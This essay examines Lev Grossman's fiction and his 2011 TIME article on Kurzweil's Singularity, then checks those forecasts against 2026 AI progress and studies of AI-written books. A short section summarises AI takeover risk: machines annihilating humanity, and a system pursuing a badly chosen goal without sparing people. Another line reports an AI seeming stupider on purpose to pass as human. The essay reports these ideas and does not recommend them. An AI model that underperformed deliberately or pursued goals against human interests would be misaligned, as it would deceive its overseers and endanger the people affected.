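Much of The Magicians is about studying magic. Students at Brakebills learn dead languages and many hand positions, and they must adjust every spell to what Grossman calls the Circumstances, such as the time of day and the phase of the moon. In their fourth year, the college sends them to Antarctica to practise for months in silence. When Quentin's friends reach Fillory, the Circumstances are different, so they have to relearn spells they already knew, and some of the friends do this much faster than others.

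Mistakes with magic have severe consequences. Quentin, bored in class, tampers with a teacher's spell, and the Beast gets in and eats a student. Alice beats Martin only by drawing on more power than she can control, which burns away her body and leaves a niffin, a malicious spirit of pure magic.

Grossman told Seliger how he had arrived at this. In Lewis's books, he said, magic is close to miracle, and the people who practise it are mostly wicked. In Ursula K. Le Guin's Earthsea books, it is a language. In J. K. Rowling's, it is almost a technology, which works if you wave the wand properly and say the right word. "It seems very easy," he said. He wanted to know why it might be hard, and why some people could not do it at all.

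Eliot gives Quentin five reasons why most people cannot do magic. They are not clever enough, they are not "obsessive and miserable enough" to do the work, they have no teachers, or they lack the character to handle so much power. And some people have all of these advantages and still fail, for reasons nobody knows. Grossman left that last reason unexplained on purpose. He said that if he explained everything, magic would become "thermodynamics". He also kept computers out of Brakebills because he wanted it to look like a nineteenth-century country house, and he called the rule that excludes electronics "an absolutely essential cheat".

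Grossman has since rejected the idea that misery makes good writers, as it is said to make good magicians. He told New York magazine that people in his family associated creativity with poor mental health and that they were "completely wrong". Quentin comes to much the same view, since he does his best magic in the third book, when he is calmer and has stopped expecting magic to make him happy.

Grossman told Seliger that he left out a villain like Voldemort for most of the story because a single great enemy pulls everybody to one side or the other. This only partly solved the problem of writing a novel about shades of grey, because Quentin and his friends still do a great deal of killing. Grossman had written a long argument among the characters about whether they were entitled to kill Fillory's monsters, but he cut it as tedious.

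### Julia, and the people Brakebills turns away

*The Magician King* came out in August 2011, six months after the Singularity story. Quentin is a king of Fillory, slightly bored, and goes looking for a quest. He eventually has to collect seven golden keys to stop the gods from closing the loophole through which human beings get their magic. Grossman told NC State that he has no religion but has read a lot of mythology, and that if you follow magic far enough up the food chain "you're bound to hit a god eventually".

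Half of the book follows Julia, Quentin's friend from school, who took the Brakebills exam the same day he did and failed. The college wipes the memories of people it rejects, but the spell did not hold on Julia, and she cannot stop thinking about what she saw. She finds a network of safe houses where amateurs trade simple spells, learns all the spells they have, and joins a group of brilliant, damaged, self-taught magicians in the south of France. They try to summon a goddess in the hope of gaining greater power, but Reynard the Fox, a trickster god, comes instead. He kills most of them, rapes Julia and takes her humanity.

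Julia's story casts doubt on Eliot's speech to Quentin, in which he said "We're the lucky ones" as though talent explained who got in. Julia has the talent and works harder than anyone at the college, so the examiners were wrong about her. The only one of Eliot's five requirements she lacks is teachers. Brakebills gives its students instruction, company and somebody to step in when a spell goes wrong, and Julia has to take the same risks without any of that. Grossman was well placed to write about such a college. He told Seliger that he had always been drawn to "large, powerful institutions" like Harvard, Yale and Time Incorporated, because they seemed safe. He had also been turned away, as Julia was, in the winter when every writing programme he applied to rejected him.

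Critics disagreed about Julia's rape. Alyssa Rosenberg, writing for ThinkProgress in 2011, objected less to its graphic detail than to its finality, since Julia can heal only by accepting that her humanity is gone. She also disliked that a woman Quentin had failed must suffer this way "to wake Quentin up". Choire Sicha, reviewing the trilogy for Slate in 2014, called the rape the "dodgiest event" in the three books but thought Grossman had meant it to be horrifying and had succeeded. Rosenberg's point about Quentin is hard to answer, because Julia's suffering does lead to his moral growth. At the climax, he takes on her debt to the gods and loses his throne for it.

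### *The Magician's Land* and the reception of the trilogy

In *The Magician's Land* (2014), Quentin is back on Earth, teaching at Brakebills, where the college finally identifies his special gift as mending small objects. He loses the job, joins a gang of thieves, and turns Alice from a niffin back into a human, which at first makes her furious with him. Away from the main action, one of the surviving magicians from France kills Reynard. Fillory is dying, so Quentin kills its two gods, uses their power to rebuild it, and then gives the power up. Afterwards he and Alice make a small new land of their own. Over three books, Quentin goes from reading about another world to ruling one and finally to making one. This progression is Grossman's answer to Quentin's unhappiness, in which the wish for another world was not childish but having it granted could never have been enough.

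Reviewers mostly liked all three *Magicians* novels. Emily VanDerWerff of The A.V. Club gave *The Magicians* an A and called it "a sad dream of what it means to want something badly". In The New York Times, Edan Lepucki thought the third book the strongest. The hostile blog Scrivener's Error complained about the thin plot of *The Magicians*, and in doing so objected to the same quality VanDerWerff admired. The college years are episodic, and a reader who does not care about Quentin's disappointment has little else to follow.

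Billington (2015), in *The Disenchantment of The Magician’s Land*, reviewed the third book for a Princeton student paper after Grossman had spoken to a class there. She found the slang in the dialogue forced and thought it got in the way of the deeper parts of the story. Several other students asked Grossman whether readers would still understand the slang in years to come. He said he had set out to "violate the convention" that people in fantasy novels talk like the English. The objection is partly a matter of taste, but slang dates quickly, and Quentin's friends already sound like people from about 2009.

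*The Magicians* reached the New York Times bestseller list and sold in 22 countries. In 2011 Grossman won the John W. Campbell Award for Best New Writer, fourteen years after his first novel. He was eligible because the award is for writers new to science fiction and fantasy, and *Warp* and *Codex* counted as neither. The Syfy channel's television version ran for five seasons from 2015 to 2020. Its writers made the characters graduate students and told Julia's story alongside Quentin's from the start. Grossman now sees the original novel as an early example of "dark academia", a label coined after he wrote it for moody stories about elite colleges.

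### Children's books, a film and King Arthur

*The Silver Arrow* (2020) is a children's novel about a girl whose rich uncle gives her a steam train, which carries talking animals. It was a finalist for the Mythopoeic Award, and Grossman wrote a sequel, *The Golden Swift* (2022). He also adapted his short story "The Map of Tiny Perfect Things" (2016) for a film released in 2021, about two teenagers who repeatedly relive the same day and set out to map all the small, lovely things that happen in it. His other scripts have not been produced, and he told Harvard Magazine that fantasy is "very cheap to write but expensive to produce".

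*The Bright Sword* (2024), Grossman's first novel for adults in ten years, begins where most versions of the King Arthur story end. A boy called Collum arrives at Camelot hoping to become a knight and learns that Arthur and most of the knights of the Round Table are dead. The few surviving knights have to find Britain a new king. Grossman took the idea partly from *Game of Thrones*, in which a king's death sets off the story, and wondered what would happen if the king were Arthur.

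Grossman gave much of *The Bright Sword* to the minor knights, in a structure borrowed from Chaucer's *Canterbury Tales*. In earlier versions of the legend, Dinadan usually gets a few jokes and disappears, and Grossman knew of no earlier writer who had asked why Palomides came to Britain or why he stayed. One of the knights is gay. Grossman told *Locus* that T. H. White, whose *The Once and Future King* he had loved since junior high school, was probably gay but could not have written such a character. Grossman also wanted readers who did not care for stories of this kind to find something in them, and tried "not to show everybody how woke I am".

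The research was slow because the Arthur legend mixes two periods. Arthur, if he lived at all, lived in about the sixth century, but medieval writers gave him the armour, castles and tournaments of their own day. Rereading Thomas Malory's fifteenth-century *Le Morte d'Arthur*, Grossman was struck that Arthur rules a country the Romans have only recently left, and he made the damage done by their empire one of the novel's main subjects. A television version is in development.

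His first picture book, *The God of Sleep*, came out on March 24, 2026, with illustrations by Huynh Kim Liên. The sun god wants to go to bed and searches the realm of the gods for the god of sleep. This was the other good idea that came to Grossman in a dream. He dreamed that he was reading his children Mem Fox's *Where Is the Green Sheep?* and found gods in place of the sheep. He wrote about thirty drafts. The text rhymes, and he told Publishers Weekly that he considers it a poem, although he had always sworn to leave poetry to his father. He deliberately included a forced rhyme every four or five rhymes, because he thinks it is good for a child "to know that you're working hard".

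## The 2011 cover story on Kurzweil and the Singularity

TIME published "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal" online on February 10, 2011, and ran it as the cover story of its February 21 issue. The magazine's circulation was then more than three million, and many of its readers had probably never heard of the Singularity. Grossman had to explain the idea from scratch and get readers to take it seriously enough to finish the article.

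### Curves, and a date

The story opens in February 1965, when Kurzweil, then 17, appeared on the television game show *I've Got a Secret* and played a short piece on the piano. The panel had to guess his secret, and a comedian worked out that a computer had composed the music. Kurzweil received $200. He had built the computer himself, but his age impressed the panellists more. Grossman thought they had missed the point, which was that a machine was creating art, something people think of as self-expression and which ought to require a self.

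Kurzweil made several fortunes from his inventions, including a machine that reads print aloud to blind people. Around 1980 he wanted to know how good computers would be by the time he finished a product, so he plotted how much computing power $1,000 would buy and found that it doubled every couple of years. The curve held when he extended it back to 1900, through vacuum tubes and relays, and he found similar curves for the cost of sequencing DNA and the number of internet hosts. He called this exponential improvement in technology the law of accelerating returns. He thinks people resist the idea because their brains evolved to predict in straight lines, as when they judge where an animal will be in 20 seconds.

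The doubling rate of "every couple of years" was probably too slow. According to a passage near the end of the article, Kurzweil liked to point out that an average mobile phone cost a millionth as much as the computer he had used at MIT 40 years earlier and was a thousand times as powerful. That is a billionfold gain per dollar, which takes about 30 doublings, or one every 16 months. Doubling every two years would give only a millionfold gain over the same period. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*, a review of Kurzweil's 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, puts the growth in computing power at 20 quadrillion times in 80 years, or a doubling every 18 months or so.

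But the curves measure speed and price, not intelligence, so Grossman turned to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a still better one. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left people far behind. In the 1980s the science fiction novelist Vernor Vinge named this scenario the Singularity, after the places in astrophysics, such as the inside of a black hole, where the ordinary rules of physics do not apply. In 1993 he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years.

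Grossman combines these two arguments, but they are easier to judge separately. Kurzweil extrapolates a trend, while Good describes a feedback loop that could start whenever somebody built a clever enough machine, provided that each improvement did not make the next one much harder to find. So Good's argument gives no date, and strictly speaking, neither do Kurzweil's curves. Exponential curves never reach infinity, though Grossman writes that they rocket "toward infinity", and no point on such a curve is special, so Kurzweil had to choose a date. "I set the date for the Singularity", he wrote in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, in a passage that The New York Review of Books quoted.

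Kurzweil predicted that scientists would reverse-engineer the human brain by the mid-2020s and that computers would match human intelligence by the end of that decade. In 2045, he estimated, the amount of AI created would be about a billion times all the human intelligence alive in 2011. If computing power per dollar doubled every 16 months from 2029 to 2045, it would grow only about 4,000-fold. The rest of the increase would have to come from building vast numbers of machines or from doublings that kept getting shorter, and Grossman does not explain which Kurzweil had in mind.

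### The summit, and living long enough

Grossman did some of his reporting in August 2010 at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, the annual conference of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small research group. He described the summit as "a curious blend of Davos and UFO convention". The speakers included neuroscientists, an expert on the minds of grey parrots and the professional debunker James Randi. Enthusiasts for floating cities handed out pamphlets.

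After AI, people talked most about life extension. Aubrey de Grey, a British biologist, sees ageing as the build-up of seven kinds of damage, which doctors could in principle repair from time to time, as mechanics do with vintage cars. To show that life extension had a scientific basis, Grossman described a Harvard experiment with telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds the ends of chromosomes. He wrote that researchers gave it to mice with age-related degeneration and the mice "got younger". He left out that the researchers had engineered those mice to lack the enzyme. Restoring it repaired a defect that normal mice do not have, so the result is much weaker evidence that the enzyme could treat old age.

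Kurzweil took up to 200 pills and supplements a day. His father had died of heart disease at 58, and Kurzweil hoped to stay alive until superintelligent machines could deal with ageing properly. (He will be 97 in 2045.) He also hoped to bring his father back to life.

TIME's headline links immortality to 2045 more closely than Grossman's article does. In the article, 2045 is the date of the Singularity, and Grossman gives no year for the end of death. He reports only that Kurzweil and many others took seriously the idea that many people already alive would become "functionally immortal".

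### "A serious hypothesis"

Readers can easily mistake Kurzweil's opinions for Grossman's, because Grossman often leaves out "he believes" and describes the future in the present tense. For example, he presents Kurzweil's forecast that "we ditch Darwin and take charge of our own evolution" as if it were TIME's.

Grossman's own view is more guarded. He calls the Singularity "a serious hypothesis about the future of life on Earth" and says it is no more science fiction than a weather forecast. The comparison is poor, because weather forecasters find out within days whether they were right and so learn how far to trust their methods. By the end he hedges, writing that in a century Kurzweil and de Grey might look like the Founding Fathers or as dated as Disney's Tomorrowland, because "nothing gets old as fast as the future". He admires them for taking the future seriously, even if they turn out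 to be "dead wrong".

Grossman gives the sceptics some room. He mentions the charge that the Singularity is a Silicon Valley version of the Rapture, and he asks whether a machine that could pass for human would be conscious and whether a scanned mind would still be the same person. But the only scientist he names as a dissenter is the biologist Dennis Bray, who spoke at the summit. Bray argued that cells can adopt many more states than circuits. In his account, chemical changes to proteins combine with one another and with the proteins' positions in the cell, so that the cell can store an almost infinite amount of information. Kurzweil usually answered such objections by saying that critics underestimate exponential growth, and he challenged biologists to name any mechanism in the brain that software could not model or match.

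Bray gave a good reason to think that copying a brain will be very hard, but nobody in the article points out that a machine may not have to copy one to be intelligent.

### One paragraph on danger

Grossman gives much less space to the risks of AI than to immortality. He first raises them in a list of possible futures, where "Maybe the computers will turn on humanity and annihilate us" comes after cyborgs, longer lives and uploaded minds. He returns to them in only one later paragraph, where Kurzweil concedes that some risk is unavoidable because nobody knows what a highly advanced AI would choose to do. Grossman notes that the Singularity Institute wants to make sure AI is "friendly", and adds in his own voice that a species that brings a stronger rival into its habitat is making "a basic Darwinian error".

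This is the most alarming sentence in the article, but Grossman does not develop it. He names one of the institute's advisers, the investor Peter Thiel, but none of its researchers, who could have told him how they expected things to go wrong. They feared a rebellion less than a machine that very competently pursued a badly chosen goal and had no reason to spare the people in its way. Grossman moves on to Kurzweil's case against banning the technology. Kurzweil argues that a ban would require a totalitarian government, drive the work underground, and make it hard for responsible scientists to get the tools to build defences. He may be right, but this does not explain how anyone would make an AI friendly. Very few people worked on that problem in 2011, though, and a profile of an optimist was unlikely to dwell on it.

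### Believers, a summary and a sceptic

People who already took the Singularity seriously were pleased with the article. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, welcomed "prominent and generally favorable coverage" and reprinted the weather-forecast passage and the ending. *TIME's report on our robotic future*, in The Week, reduced the article to its five "most extreme" predictions and left out Bray and all of Grossman's doubts. It also attributed the forecast that humanity might be obsolete by 2045 to TIME ("says the magazine ominously"), although Grossman was only reporting it.

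The science writer Carl Zimmer covered the previous summit, held in New York in 2009, more thoroughly in *Can You Live Forever?*, a book chapter that Scientific American published. He went as a sceptic and afterwards asked researchers in the relevant fields about what he had heard. None of them took Kurzweil's vision seriously, but they did not laugh at him either. Olaf Sporns, a neuroscientist who maps the connections in the brain, said of uploading a mind, "This is not going to happen", but he thought robots with humanlike cognition were only a matter of time. The psychologist Gary Marcus worried that people might build a machine able to expand its own intelligence without their help, and wanted them to start planning for it.

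Zimmer also checked Kurzweil's record of predictions, which Grossman had supported with a compliment from Bill Gates. In 1990 Kurzweil predicted that a computer would be world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 1999 he predicted that bioengineered treatments would greatly reduce deaths from cancer and heart disease within ten years, but they did not. Zimmer said the failures occurred because scientific understanding does not keep pace with technological power. By October 2009, for example, scientists had sequenced the complete genomes of 4,087 flu viruses, but New Yorkers facing swine flu could still only wash their hands and wait for a vaccine.

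This objection is stronger than Bray's because it explains Kurzweil's correct predictions as well as his wrong ones. He predicted well when progress needed only more computing power, and badly when it first required understanding a living thing.

### The forecasts in late 2026

The predictions in Grossman's article have divided in the same way. The mid-2020s have passed, and nobody has reverse-engineered the human brain. The neuroscientist Henry Markram, whose Blue Brain project in Lausanne had simulated about 10,000 neurons from a rat, hoped to have a complete virtual human brain running within ten years. A human brain has roughly 100 billion neurons, so the simulation would have had to double in size about every five months. Even Kurzweil was doubtful, because somebody would then have to educate the brain. Blue Brain closed in 2024 without producing a virtual human brain. Medicine still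 has no proven treatment for ageing itself.

In 2011 Grossman wrote that AI programs "don't make conversation at parties" and that each could master only one narrow task, such as playing chess or interpreting search queries. Strong AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, did not exist. Chatbots now talk fluently about almost anything. Kurzweil had predicted in 1999 that by 2029 a machine would pass a basic Turing test, which requires it to pass for human in conversation. The New Republic reports that he now says he was too cautious, because an AI in 2024 already had to make itself seem stupider to be convincing as a human.

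Some of the people building these systems expect AGI by about Kurzweil's date or sooner. In October 2026, The Free Press Journal's "'It's Soon'" reported that Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, expected it within two to three years. In November, another co-founder, Shane Legg, put the chance of "Minimal AGI", presumably a lower standard, at over 50% before 2028, according to Digg's "Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot". Both men have spent their careers trying to build AGI and may be too hopeful. Still, a forecast of human-level AI by the end of the 2020s no longer sounds wild to most people, as it did in 2011.

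Kurzweil seems to have been about right on when human-level AI would arrive but wrong about how. He expected scientists to understand the brain first and then build the AI. Instead, engineers trained large neural networks, programs made of simple units very loosely modelled on neurons, without knowing in detail how a brain works. This took enormous computing power, as he had expected. Grossman never mentions neural networks, although Kurzweil knew a good deal about them. When Kurzweil was a teenager, Frank Rosenblatt invited him to work on the Perceptron, one of the first neural networks, and Kurzweil's 1990 book introduced them to the public.

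Grossman's main example of progress was Watson, an IBM computer that was about to play the quiz show *Jeopardy!* against two former champions. He wrote that strong AI would arrive "bit by bit", and that Watson would be one of the bits. Watson won, but today's chatbots come from a different line of research. Vinge had predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within 30 years, a period that ended in 2023. Superhuman intelligence did not exist then, but the means to create it may have, if language models can lead to it.

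### What Grossman has said about AI since

In 2011 Grossman listed writing books among the things a machine might do once it matched human intelligence, along with driving cars and being witty at cocktail parties. He later tweeted that he found it hard to imagine that, on the present course, AI would not have "the lion's share of the literary marketplace" in 10 to 15 years. Lit Hub's *Authors of different genres react to the AI threat* quotes the tweet. The tweet almost certainly dates from 2023, because the article also mentions that the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld had just closed to submissions after a flood of machine-written stories, which happened early that year.

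In June 2025 Grossman joined an attempt to change that course, as one of the first signatories of Lit Hub's *Against AI*, an open letter to American publishers. OPB's *Authors petition publishers to curtail their use of AI* (2025) reported that more than 70 authors signed at first and that over 1,100 people added their names within a day. The signatories asked publishers to promise never to release books "created by machines". AI companies had trained their systems on millions of books, and the signatories also condemned "the theft of our art", as quoted in Kirkus Reviews' *Authors Sign Letter Against Books Generated by AI*.

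Otherwise he has said very little about AI in public. He did not mention it when he discussed *The Bright Sword* on *The Orthogonal Bet*, a podcast from the investment firm Lux Capital, although the host compared magic to computer programming and brought up the superintelligent minds in Iain Banks's Culture novels. Grossman did say that modern fantasy developed partly as "a way of understanding technology", and that its readers live in the aftermath of a technological revolution. He is writing a space opera, as a graphic novel, in which even the higher beings have "hit the ceiling of their ability to make sense of anything", unlike Kurzweil's "intergalactic godlings", as Grossman called them in 2011.

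### How many books AI writes, and how many it sells

Two studies from 2026 provide early evidence about his prediction. AI already accounts for a very large share of new titles but a much smaller share of sales.

In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, the economists Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) found that new English-language ebook releases on Amazon rose from about 100,000 a month in early 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. They also ran 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 titles through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. It found almost no AI text in books from before 2023, but the share of new titles containing it reached 30% during 2023, 45% during 2024 and over 60% during 2025.

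Most of these books have hardly any readers. Reimers and Waldfogel had no sales figures for them, so they used the number of customer ratings instead. Books with AI text averaged 5.9 ratings and the others 81.9, so the AI books made up roughly 30% of the titles tested but received about 3% of the ratings. The human-written books had more time to collect ratings, because the sample goes back to 2020. But when the economists compared books of the same category and month, and adjusted for age, AI books still had 61% fewer ratings. Much of the difference comes from who uses AI. When they compared books by the same author, only a little over a third of the gap remained, and it shrank between 2023 and 2025. They estimate that AI books raised the value readers got from new books by about 7% in 2025, which is small for a tripling of output. Established authors published more than before.

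Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, did have sales figures, from a large publisher's daily records. They ran the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels, released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026, through Pangram. In 20% of the titles, more than a quarter of the text was AI-written. Those books accounted for 12.1% of sales and 11.3% of revenue around their launch. The proportion of titles is lower than in the other study partly because the researchers left out nonfiction, where AI is especially common, and books that had barely sold.

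Books with substantial AI text rose from almost no sales in early 2023 to about 20% of sales in the second quarter of 2026, and books with a little AI text accounted for another 19%. Among books with no AI text, revenue per title was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in seven of eight genres. This is compatible with the finding that established authors are publishing more, since they can publish more while earning less from each book. Chakrabarty and colleagues also report that the number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew only ninefold. This is weaker evidence of a glut. They counted only books released since January 2023, so the number on sale was bound to climb from a very low start, and older books usually sell less than new ones.

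If sales of books with substantial AI text kept growing linearly, they would pass half of this market in about 2031, before the earliest date Grossman gave. But linear extrapolation is no more reliable than exponential extrapolation, and self-published genre fiction is the part of the book trade most open to AI. Traditional publishers can still refuse AI-written books, and in 2026 Hachette cancelled a horror novel, *Shy Girl*, after an independent analysis found it to be largely machine-written. Despite the surge in new books, Reimers and Waldfogel found no improvement in the 200 most popular new books in each category and month.

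In 2012, Grossman applied to genre novels Clayton Christensen's theory that cheap products enter at the bottom of a market and then take it over. The theory fits AI-written books much better. They are cheap, they sell mostly at the bottom of the market, and the gap in popularity is closing. So far, Grossman's own genre, fantasy, has suffered least. Chakrabarty and colleagues group it with supernatural fiction and horror, and this was the only category where books with no AI text earned more per title in 2025 than in 2023 (35% more). AI had also reached this category later, and to a lesser extent, than any other.
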